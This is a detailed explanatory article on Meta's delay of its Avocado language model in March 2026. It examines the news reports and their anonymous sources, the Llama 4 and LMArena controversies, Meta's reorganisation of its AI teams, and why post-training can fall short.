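# Meta's Avocado delay of March 2026: the reported performance shortfalls and the evidence for them

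## Meta's AI effort from Llama 4 to Avocado

Avocado was Meta's code name for a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, that it was preparing for early 2026. On 12 March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Avocado from March to at least May because it trailed rival models in the company's internal tests. Meta released it on 8 April as Muse Spark, earlier than the report had suggested.

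Meta has published neither the tasks nor the scores from those internal tests, so nobody outside the company can check them. Outsiders have to judge the shortfall from indirect evidence, which is easier to interpret with some knowledge of how companies build and test these models and of how badly the previous year had gone for Meta.

### How companies build and test a large model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training comes next and uses the most computing power. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of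 thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for producing the outputs they want when it attempts tasks (reinforcement learning). The reward can be based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. Much of the progress during 2025 came from this stage and from "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The extra steps use more computing power and help most on hard problems.

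During post-training, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet the specification they have set, according to Bengio and colleagues. An AI company's internal launch date is therefore partly a forecast of when the model will meet that specification, and it can slip if the model falls short. An outsider can't tell from the delay alone whether the problem lies in pre-training, which is expensive to redo, or in post-training, where a few more weeks might be enough.

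Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that let developers score different models on the same questions. If the questions are in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, its score comes out too high. Good results before release also often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions. A company's private tests may be less exposed to contamination, but nobody else can check them.

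The term "frontier model" has no agreed threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reserves it for models at or near the state of the art, so a model's status depends on its contemporaries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed minimum for size or computing power and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. Delay therefore matters, because a model that would have been at the frontier in October can, unchanged, be behind it in March.

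### Llama 4 and its reception

Until 2025 Meta's main models were called Llama and were open-weight, meaning that anyone who accepted the licence could download the parameters and run the models themselves. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were closed, so customers could use them only through those companies' services.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models of its new Llama 4 generation, Scout and Maverick. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, though each uses only 17 billion at a time. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta had already used it as a "teacher" for Maverick, training the smaller model partly to imitate the larger one's outputs. Meta claimed that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's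 Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised news of a fourth model, for reasoning, within a month.

The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions an earlier report that Meta had postponed Llama 4 several times before launch because it fell short of the company's own benchmark expectations. If that report was right, Meta had already delayed at least one model over its performance before Avocado.

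Independent tests of the two released models were mixed. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. The Decoder (2025) reported that Maverick scored 49 and Scout 36 on the version then in use, compared with 53 for V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within days, Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a valid way to answer multiple-choice questions, and Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 with no change to the model. That seven-point gain was larger than the original four-point gap between Maverick and V3, so a difference of a few index points between two models can depend on the marking rules.

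Llama 4 failed much more clearly on long documents. The website Fiction.live tests whether a model can follow a long, layered story, including what each character knows at each point. On stories of 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6 percent right, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent. Meta had advertised Scout as able to handle ten million tokens.

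Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on outside services that were still getting their versions of the models to run properly. He also denied an allegation that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test questions. Faulty set-ups probably explain some of the bad first impressions, but only very faulty ones could explain a gap of more than sixty percentage points.

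### The LMArena dispute

The dispute that most damaged Meta's credibility concerned LMArena, a public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Meta's announcement gave Maverick a rating of 1417, enough for second place, and in the same sentence attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Several testers found that Maverick did noticeably worse elsewhere than its ranking implied.

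LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, which voters evidently liked. LMArena's statistical correction for length and style moved the model from second place to fifth. The standard version, which LMArena then added to the leaderboard, ranked 32nd on 12 April. Ranks on this leaderboard exaggerate differences, since many models score within a few points of each other and some widely used Anthropic models also ranked low, but a gap of thirty places is still large. LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and announced that it was tightening its policies.

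Whether this was cheating depends on how one interprets the leaderboard's rules. The German technology publisher Heise ran the headline *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but its reporter conceded that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. There was no notice, however, that the result did not apply to the model Meta was giving away.

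In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from the end of April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought up Maverick's low ranking. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He said that many benchmarks were easy to game, that chasing them had led Meta astray, and that the company would go by how people used its assistant, Meta AI. His criticism of leaderboards is reasonable, but slightly odd coming from a company that had put the tuned version's score in its launch announcement a few weeks earlier.

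Researchers who studied the leaderboard also observed as many as 27 Meta models in private testing in a single month before the Llama 4 launch. They argued that such testing lets a company try many variants and go forward with whichever scores best. LMArena called this misleading, saying it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Maverick's original rating is hard to reconcile with that defence.

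The affair is a good reason to discount the scores Meta publishes for its own models. It is a much weaker reason to doubt internal results that make Meta look bad, though the people who leak them to reporters may have their own motives.

### Behemoth

In the same interview, Zuckerberg described Behemoth as "our first model that's sort of at the frontier", implying that Meta's earlier models were not. He told Patel that Behemoth was so big that Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to post-train it.

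About two weeks later, on 15 May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth. According to the Reuters summary, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (Babu, 2025), Meta had internally planned to release the model in April, to coincide with its conference for AI developers, then moved the date to June, and then to the fall or later.

The Journal's sources were people "familiar with the matter". In the full story, Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), they said engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly and staff wondered whether it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Some researchers worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims about it. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, and the company was considering significant management changes. A Meta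 spokesman declined to comment. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders knew about the schedule it missed only from leaks.

Behemoth's delay doesn't seem to have been caused by a limit that every lab had reached. Other labs were also behind schedule at the time. OpenAI still hadn't released GPT-5, which it had originally expected around the middle of 2024, and Anthropic was late with a large model of its own. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, of New York University's Center for Data Science, told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs". But later in 2025, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, according to Bengio and colleagues.

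Meta never released Behemoth. The anonymous sources were right that it was in trouble, and even "fall or later" was too optimistic. This precedent is one reason to take the very similar story about Avocado seriously. It is weaker evidence for the sources' account of the causes, since a company can shelve a model for several reasons, including cost and a change of leadership.

### Scale AI, Meta Superintelligence Labs and TBD Lab

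The management changes came within weeks and were expensive. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, including Google and OpenAI. Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, sources say* (2025) attributed the $14.3 billion price to two people familiar with the deal. Scale announced only that the deal valued it at $29 billion, but 49 percent of that is about $14.2 billion, which is consistent with the leaked figure. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounded the price up and reported that the shares carried no voting rights.

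$14.3 billion is a lot of money for a non-voting minority stake in Scale, and much of what Meta was paying for was probably Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, reported that Wang would join a team at Meta working on "superintelligence". The term has no agreed definition but usually means AI that far surpasses people at practically everything.

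In an internal memo on 30 June, Zuckerberg announced that he was gathering Meta's AI teams into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and making Wang the company's first chief AI officer. Goldman (2025) obtained the memo for Fortune in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, took over AI products and applied research. The memo also announced a new lab for "the next generation of our models". This lab, TBD Lab, went on to build Avocado under Wang.

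Meta staffed the division by hiring from its competitors. The memo named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some pay offers were rumoured to be $100 million. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the hiring to a home break-in. Fortune (2025) reported that in July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the new group's chief scientist. Zhao would report to Wang.

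Goldman saw a risk in putting Wang, who is not a computer scientist, in charge of so many computer scientists. According to the Journal's May story, 11 of the 14 Meta researchers on the paper that introduced the first Llama had already left the company. In August Wang led another reorganisation, which split MSL into TBD Lab, the older research group FAIR, a products group and an infrastructure group. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared about superintelligence mainly as a means to better products and more advertising. Meta cut 600 jobs at MSL in October. In November its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had built up FAIR, left to start a company.

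Avocado's builders were therefore a new, well-funded team with famous names, inside a division that Meta kept reorganizing. TBD Lab had only about eight months between the memo of 30 June 2025 and a March 2026 release to hire people, settle on methods, pre-train a model and post-train it. A delay of a couple of months would not be surprising even if the work were going fairly well.

The first press reports of a Meta model called Avocado appeared in December 2025. By then Meta's executives had been discussing for months whether to keep their next model closed, which would be a break with Llama. Rival companies had not waited for TBD Lab to finish, and three of the five models that matter most for judging Avocado came out in February and March 2026:

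- March 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first of its Gemini 2.5 models.
- November 2025: Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first of its Gemini 3 models.
- February 2026: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.
- February 2026: Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- March 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.4.

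## What the March 2026 reports said, and who their sources were

Almost everything outsiders knew in March 2026 about Avocado's weaknesses came from the New York Times and Reuters. Eli Tan of the Times broke the story on 12 March, and Reuters soon found its own source. Many other outlets and newsletters then retold Tan's story, mostly without new reporting, and several misreported it.

### The New York Times report

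Tan relied on three people "with knowledge of the matter" for the main claims and on two people for some of the more specific ones. Low (2026), in *Meta's New AI Release Delayed As Performance Lags Google, OpenAI, Anthropic*, reproduced the article at length with its attributions:

| Claim | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Zuckerberg looks increasingly unlikely to reach the frontier by his own deadline | Three people |
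| Avocado trails leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing | "The people" |
| Avocado beats Meta's previous model and Gemini 2.5 | "Two of the people" |
| Avocado is weaker than Gemini 3.0 | The same two |
| Meta has moved the release from March to at least May | "The people" |
| Leaders of Meta's AI division have discussed licensing Gemini for a time, without deciding | "The people" |
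| TBD Lab set a mid-March target when post-training began in January | "Two people" |
| In summer 2025 Zuckerberg and Wang leaned towards a closed model | "Two people" |

"The people" presumably means the original three. It is unclear whether the two people in each of the last two rows are among those three, because Tan didn't write "two of the people" there. The article therefore draws on at least three people and conceivably as many as seven.

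The ranking against Gemini is the most informative claim in the article, but it has fewer sources than the vaguer claim that Avocado trailed the leaders. Perhaps the third person hadn't seen the comparison or wouldn't discuss it. It seems less likely that this person disputed the ranking, since Tan would have had good reason to mention that.

Tan dated the two Google models to March and November 2025, so they were almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. If Avocado fell between them, it had reached a level that Google passed sometime between those dates, which put Meta roughly four to twelve months behind Google at the time of the report. A four-month lag would be respectable for a lab less than a year old, but twelve months would be a poor return on what Meta had spent. Google had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, so even a model equal to Gemini 3 Pro would have trailed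 Google's best.

This estimate treats ability as a single quantity, which it isn't. The two sources seem to have given an overall ranking, and Tan didn't link it to particular tests. Avocado could have been better than Gemini 3 Pro at writing and worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at programming, and still have ranked between them on average.

The broader claim is similarly imprecise. Tan wrote that Avocado fell short of leading models from "rivals like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic" in reasoning, coding and writing. That could mean that models from all three companies beat Avocado in all three skills, or only that at least one rival model beat it in each skill. Tan did not name any OpenAI or Anthropic model.

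Tan also attributed the delay to the test scores. That is plausible, but companies also delay models for safety testing or because the products that will use them aren't ready. A source who knew the test results and the new date could have inferred the link without hearing it from an executive.

According to the article, TBD Lab finished pre-training at the end of 2025 and chose the mid-March target in January, which left at most about ten weeks for post-training. The lab presumably wouldn't have picked such an early date if it already thought the pre-trained model was weak. heise's *Dissatisfied with performance* compared Tan's story with an earlier report that pre-training had gone well, and suggested that Meta may have become dissatisfied only afterwards. The dates fit that suggestion, but they don't show that post-training was at fault, because some weaknesses of a base model become obvious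 only when developers try to teach it harder tasks.

### Reuters and its own source

Reuters covered the story twice. *Meta delays rollout of new AI model, NYT reports* (Rajan, 2026) summarized the Times report in one sentence, with a note that Reuters "could not immediately verify" it. News agencies often use this format to pass on another outlet's story quickly, and it doesn't imply that anyone at Reuters doubted Tan's reporting.

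Reuters then published a longer version, in which Rajan, Nair and Paul cited "a person familiar with the matter". This person said that Avocado's performance at the time fell between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and that the launch would slip to May or June. The reporters kept these statements separate from what they had taken from the Times. Their source supported the Times's account of how Avocado compared with both Gemini models and, roughly, its new launch date. Only the Times's sources supported the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic and the claims about the three skills and the licensing talks.

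The Reuters confirmation is weaker evidence if its source was also one of Tan's, and neither story rules that out. One story gives the date as "at least May" and the other as "May or June". Someone merely repeating the newspaper would probably have repeated its date too, but one person could easily describe the same schedule differently to two reporters. The Reuters source may also have read Tan's ranking before giving the same one, and that possibility makes the agreement slightly weaker evidence than if neither newsroom had known of the other's reporting.

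Even so, Reuters' journalists had to decide for themselves whether to believe the person they were quoting. The agency's handbook, *Standards & Values*, allows news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases. The agency must trust the source, the source must have direct knowledge of the situation, and the story needs special authorisation. If the editors followed that rule here, someone at Reuters was satisfied that the source had direct knowledge. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Reuters applies the full procedure to a line confirming another outlet's scoop.

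On balance, the Gemini ranking is the best-supported part of the account. Two newsrooms, including Reuters, published it, and their sources agreed on its upper and lower limits. Only one newsroom reported the claim about OpenAI and Anthropic, though it is also the least surprising claim, given how Llama 4 had turned out.

### Transformer and the named models

Some readers came away with a much more specific version of that claim. On 13 March, the day after Tan's story, Shakeel Hashim published *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, the weekly briefing of the AI newsletter Transformer. The summary at the top said Meta's delayed model was "reportedly worse than" Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Opus 4.6, from February, and GPT-5.4, from March, were then Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, but Gemini 3 was already four months old.

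The entry on Meta, much further down in a list of company news, was more cautious. It mentioned disappointing internal tests and the delay to at least May, and named only Gemini 3 as a model that Avocado underperformed. Transformer linked to only one source for the delay, the Times article, which mentions neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4.

The two names are therefore very probably Hashim's inference. Tan had written of "leading" models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a journalist who follows the industry would know which models were leading that week. Other writers also went beyond Tan's wording, but not as far. *After spending $14 billion to build an AI super team* (Oreskovic, 2026) said that Avocado lagged the "latest" models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Rajan and colleagues also reported that the Times had compared it with rivals' latest offerings. The "leading" and "latest" models are usually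 the same, but they can differ when a company has just released something.

GPT-5.4 had been available for at most twelve days when Tan's story appeared. Meta's engineers could have tested it by then, since running a set of benchmarks through a rival's service can take as little as a day or two. But they had been post-training Avocado since January, and many of the comparisons that worried them may well have been with older OpenAI models. They are more likely to have compared Avocado with Opus 4.6, which had been available for longer.

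Avocado was probably still worse than both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That follows if it was weaker than Gemini 3 Pro and the other two were at least as good as Gemini 3 Pro in the skills Meta tested. But the word "reportedly" is wrong, because it implies that somebody with inside knowledge had made the comparison. Nobody is on record as having done so, and Hashim's summary shouldn't count as evidence that Meta tested Avocado against Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

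### How the story changed in retelling

Nearly all the outlets that carried the story relied on Tan's reporting, so their number adds little to the evidence. Their versions differ mainly in how much detail they left out. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* was one of the better ones, keeping the three sources, the mid-March target, the three skills and both comparisons with Gemini. But its readers would assume that all three sources had vouched for the Gemini ranking.

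Only writers who copied Tan's paragraphs whole preserved the distinction between three sources and two. John Gruber did so on the technology blog Daring Fireball, as did Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*. Gruber (2026) added that he suspected Meta might be a year or more away from a competitive model, because he saw no reason for the company to consider licensing Gemini if it might ship Avocado in May.

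Other writers made the sources sound closer to Meta than Tan had. heise referred to "internal sources", and PetaPixel's *Meta's New AI Image Model Doing Badly in Testing, Report Says* (2026) placed them inside Meta. They may well have been employees, since Tan said they lacked permission to discuss confidential matters, but the same could be true of contractors, advisers and people at partner companies. TLDR's *Meta's AI flop, Google Maps redesign, Perplexity Agent API* (2026) left the sources out altogether, which made the test results read like established facts. It also omitted that Avocado had beaten Gemini 2.5, so its readers saw "flop" and a list of stronger rivals, with no sign that the model was an improvement on anything.

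Other outlets also made the gap sound larger than Tan had. Quartz wrote that Avocado trailed on "essentially, everything", and then listed the same three skills as Tan. Those skills, reasoning, coding and writing, cover a lot of what people use these models for, but not interpreting images, searching the web or working in many languages, for example. The newsletter Forward Future merged two claims into one, writing that Avocado fell short of Gemini 3.0 specifically on reasoning, coding and writing "benchmarks", and called this "a meaningful gap". Tan's sources had given no size for the gap, and the article described internal tests, which may or may not have been standard benchmarks.

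A few retellings were wrong. PetaPixel described Avocado as an image and video model, probably because Tan had introduced it in the same sentence as Mango, which does generate images and video. PetaPixel also said the delay would last until at least July, but the source of that date is unclear. Saha's *Meta Pushes Back Avocado AI Launch, Licenses Gemini Tech* presented undecided talks as a completed deal in the headline and as a plan in the text. It also said Avocado had suffered delays "over the past few years", although the lab that built it was about nine months old.

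The most damaging error came on 2 April, when The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026) reported that the model was falling short of "Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3". This reversed the comparison with Gemini 2.5, the half of the ranking that favoured Meta. A model that couldn't match Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been more than a year behind Google, with no upper limit on the gap. The article cited the Reuters source on the date, so its writer had apparently seen a story that gave the correct ranking.

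Nearly all of these changes made Meta look worse. An exception is heise's, which gave May as the planned date where Tan had written "at least May". Someone who read widely about Avocado would have got a bleaker picture than someone who read only the original.

### How much the unnamed sources can establish

According to Ethics and Journalism's *Best Practices*, New York Times guidelines allow unnamed sources only for newsworthy and credible information that the paper can't report any other way. iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'* quotes a further requirement that the material be information and "not just spin or speculation". Ideally, the paper has corroboration or knows that the source has first-hand knowledge. The Avocado story seems to be a fair use of unnamed sources, since Meta was unlikely to announce that its unreleased model performed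 worse than Google's.

Tan did not explain in the article how the sources knew what they reported. Ethics and Journalism recommends describing this as closely as the agreement with the source allows, such as by saying that the person had read the minutes of a board meeting. Tan explained why the three people wanted anonymity, but "with knowledge of the matter" could describe an engineer who ran the tests, a manager who saw a slide of the results, or someone in another department who heard about them from a colleague. Tan and the editors presumably knew which it was, but readers had to trust their judgement.

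The sources' motives are unknown too, though several are possible. Tan reported that Wang had clashed with Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, over how the new models should help the advertising business. A handful of researchers had also left TBD Lab. Someone on the losing side of one of these disputes might have wanted to tell a reporter that Wang's expensive team was behind. An ally of Wang could have wanted to lower public expectations so that the launch would look better.

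Either kind of motive is more likely to make a source leave things out than invent a ranking that colleagues could recognise as false. If Avocado did well in some fourth skill, a hostile source had no reason to mention it. But two of the people volunteered, or at least confirmed, that it had beaten Gemini 2.5 and Meta's previous model. People who only wanted to do damage would probably have mentioned just the comparison with Gemini 3.

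For these reasons, the stories are good evidence that Avocado was behind the best rival models in early March, that it ranked between two known Google models, and that Meta had decided not to release it that month. A fairly large number of people at the company would have known these simple facts, and a non-specialist could have passed them on accurately. Several people gave matching accounts, and two newsrooms found them credible.

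The new release date was a forecast, and it turned out to be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April, a little over three weeks after the mid-March target and about as long before the earliest date Tan's sources had given. Meta missed its target, but by much less than the sources expected. They may have described the schedule correctly as it stood on 12 March, and Meta may then have improved the model faster than planned or decided to ship it as it was. The schedule they had may also have been out of date or deliberately cautious. The forecast's error does little to discredit the ranking, which concerned results that already existed. The April release does make Gruber's guess of a year or more look too pessimistic, at least about when Meta would have something to release.

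These sources can't establish how large the shortfall was. A model one point below Gemini 3 Pro and a model one point above Gemini 2.5 Pro would both fit the reported ranking, but a customer might find the first acceptable and the second dated. Small gaps are also unreliable, as Llama 4 Scout's seven-point jump under a changed marking rule had shown. Meta's private tests must have had their own marking rules, which nobody outside the company has seen.

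The tasks matter as much as the scores, because "coding" can mean short programming puzzles with known answers or hours of work on a large existing program, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Writing is even harder to test because a person or another model has to judge the result. If Meta used human raters, style may have swayed them, as it had swayed LMArena's voters. If it used an AI model, that model's biases would have influenced the ranking. Meta had just resolved to stop chasing leaderboards, so it may have built unusually demanding tests that made Avocado look worse than it would have on public benchmarks, but the tests could equally have been too easy.

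It is uncertain which version of Avocado the sources were describing, because neither Tan nor the Reuters reporters specified one. TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more* described an internal menu in Meta's AI app that listed several versions, including a small model with nine billion parameters, a text-only conversational model called Paricado, and "Avocado Thinking 5.6", apparently the latest in a line of reasoning models. Menu labels are weak evidence of what each version could do, but a nine-billion-parameter model and a large reasoning model would get very different results on the same test.

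The reports also omit the date of the tests. Post-training was still under way, and Rajan and colleagues described where the model "currently" stood. The sources were therefore describing an unfinished model between January and early March, and Meta had at least four more weeks to work on it before the release. This means Muse Spark's public scores can't directly prove the sources right or wrong. If Muse Spark did better in April than the sources had suggested, they may have exaggerated, or the model may have improved.

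## What Meta said and what it had planned

Meta ran the tests and set the schedule, so it knew more about Avocado than any reporter. But it also wanted to reassure investors and recruit researchers, which makes its account less reliable. Its few public statements were vague. They are most useful where Meta promised less than it could have, or didn't deny something it could have denied. Leaks about its plans are more specific, but most reached the public second-hand.

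### The January earnings call

On 28 January 2026, six weeks before the Times report, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would start releasing its new models "over the coming months". He expected the first ones to be "good" and, "more importantly", to "show the rapid trajectory that we're on". He said Meta would then "steadily push the frontier" as it released more models during the year. He gave no release date in this forecast, and the transcript, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), does not mention Avocado by name.

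This was more modest than Zuckerberg's earlier predictions. In 2024 he had predicted that Llama models would become the "most advanced in the industry", according to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), a copy of a CNBC story. In July 2025 he promised a breakthrough within about a year. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, included that promise in its summary of the Times article, and Tan's three sources thought he would probably miss the deadline. That deadline would fall in the summer of 2026 at the earliest, so in March the sources were making a prediction, and Zuckerberg hadn't yet missed anything he had promised in public.

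On the January call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked about MSL's progress and the path to a frontier model that year. Zuckerberg replied that he wasn't sure he had anything to add. He praised the team, said that "some of the early indicators look positive", and repeated that the first releases would be more about trajectory than "a single moment in time". He had already warned another analyst that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling". Zuckerberg would probably have sounded more enthusiastic if he had expected to beat Google within weeks, though Llama 4 had given him good reason not to boast about an unfinished model.

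In their summary of the call, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg sees AI returns ahead, new models on deck*, technology analysts at Constellation Research noted at the time that Zuckerberg was "managing expectations". Tan came to the same view in March, in a passage that Slashdot quoted. Constellation's reading is more telling because nobody had yet reported any bad test results, whereas Tan already had the sources' account.

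The forecast is almost impossible to get wrong, since "good" could describe a model a year behind Google's or one only slightly behind. On the same call, Meta told investors it would spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, partly to support MSL. That spending gave Zuckerberg a strong incentive to tell them the first model would be among the best in the world, if he believed it. He didn't say so, which is mild evidence that Meta already expected the model to trail the leaders.

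### Meta's replies to the March report

Meta answered the Times in March in nearly the same words Zuckerberg had used in January. A spokesman, whom The American Bazaar identified as Dave Arnold, said that, as Meta had "said publicly", its next model would be good but would mainly show the company's trajectory. He added that Meta was excited for people to see "very soon" what it had been "cooking". Reuters received the same statement and noted, in a story carried by the radio station WDEZ, that it repeated Zuckerberg's January remarks.

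Arnold neither confirmed nor denied the delay, the test results or the talks about licensing Gemini. That is weak evidence by itself, because press officers often avoid denying individual claims. If they deny one, silence about the next looks like an admission.

But Meta had disputed a story about Avocado's timing only three months earlier. After CNBC reported in December that the release had moved into 2026, a Meta spokesperson said that model training was "going according to plan" and had had "no meaningful timing changes", as Sherwood News reported. If Meta had still intended to release Avocado in March, Arnold could have said something similar. The lack of such a denial makes it more likely that the date had moved. It is weaker evidence about the test results, because the December statement was only about timing and Meta had never publicly defended Avocado's quality against a leak.

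Arnold also made the Times report sound like old news by pointing back to the January call. This was partly fair, since anyone who had listened closely to Zuckerberg in January wouldn't have expected Avocado to beat every rival. But Zuckerberg had not compared it with any particular model or told investors about a March target or a decision to abandon it. The American Bazaar reported that he had made a forecast about the "first Avocado model", but he had spoken only of "our first models".

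The only new element in the statement was "very soon". That is an odd way to describe a launch at least seven weeks off, but Muse Spark came out 27 days later. Readers in March had no good way to tell whether Arnold knew the schedule was changing again or was just using stock press language.

Meta came closest to confirming one of the test results after the release. Wang has acknowledged that Muse Spark trails rivals in coding, according to the June 2026 *Financial Times* profile *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. Few people had more reason to avoid that admission, but it concerns the finished model and covers only one of the three skills that Tan's sources mentioned.

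### The memo on Avocado's pre-training

An internal memo leaked in February had been much more positive about Avocado. The technology news site The Information reported on 4 February that Megan Fu, a product manager at MSL, had told colleagues in the memo that Meta had finished pre-training Avocado and that it was the company's most capable base model so far. Times of AI's *Meta’s Avocado AI Model Reportedly Outperforming Rivals Even Before Launch* dates the memo to 20 January, eight days before the earnings call.

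According to the memo, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, Avocado outperformed the best freely available base models. It could also compete with leading models that had already been post-trained in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance. Fu suggested that Avocado might outperform rival systems once Meta had post-trained it too, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny*.

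The Times of AI headline is therefore overstated. Fu said Avocado had beaten base models that anyone could download. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind their best products, so the comparison left out Meta's most important competitors. Fu claimed only that Avocado could compete with finished models in some areas.

Fu picked out knowledge, vision and languages, while Tan's sources in the Times report complained about reasoning, coding and writing. Both accounts could easily be accurate, since a product manager writing to colleagues would naturally mention what was going well, and people explaining a delay would mention the problems. The pattern also makes technical sense, because a model gets most of its knowledge of facts and languages from the text it processes in pre-training, while its reasoning and coding depend much more on later training.

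Reasoning and coding were the weaknesses Avocado was supposed to fix, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Readies New AI Models to Take On OpenAI and Google*, which summarised a December Wall Street Journal story. If Tan's sources were right, Avocado had improved on Meta's previous model but had not yet caught up where Meta most wanted it to.

Meta's later claims about pre-training are also compatible with a model that trailed its rivals. The company says that Muse Spark matches Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the training compute, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Maverick was a year old by then and had not led the field even when new, so matching it with less compute doesn't show that Meta could match Gemini 3.

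### Why a strong base model can still disappoint

Bosworth, the chief technology officer, was more cautious than Fu. In January he told reporters at the World Economic Forum in Davos that MSL had delivered its first important models internally that month. He called them "very good" but said a tremendous amount of work remained in post-training, according to LexisNexis' copy of a Reuters story, *Meta’s new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*.

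Much of that work is reinforcement learning, which needs tasks of the right difficulty. Suppose the model tries a programming task ten times. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce, and if every attempt succeeds, the model has little left to learn from it. The most useful tasks are ones the model solves some of the time. As the model improves, these tasks become too easy, and the developers need harder ones.

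Good tasks take a long time to make. The research firm SemiAnalysis explained in July 2026 that they must also resemble real, economically valuable work, and that developers can calibrate a task's difficulty only by having the model try it repeatedly and adjusting the task. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. At that rate, a hundred engineers would need ten weeks to produce a thousand tasks, which is about all the time Meta had before Avocado's mid-March target. Their pay would total roughly $8 million, a trivial sum for Meta. Time was the harder constraint, although Meta could buy tasks from suppliers and had presumably prepared some before January.

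Two equally good base models can therefore become products of quite different quality if one company has a better collection of tasks and more experience using them. TBD Lab had hired researchers who knew how its competitors did this, but they were doing it as a team for the first time.

Meta seems to have thought it needed better training data. In March it created an engineering group under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth, to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Fortune reported that many observers saw the group as a hedge against Wang's lab failing to deliver useful products. Computing power may also have been short. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the January call that demand for it inside the company had grown faster than supply, but she didn't say whether TBD Lab was affected.

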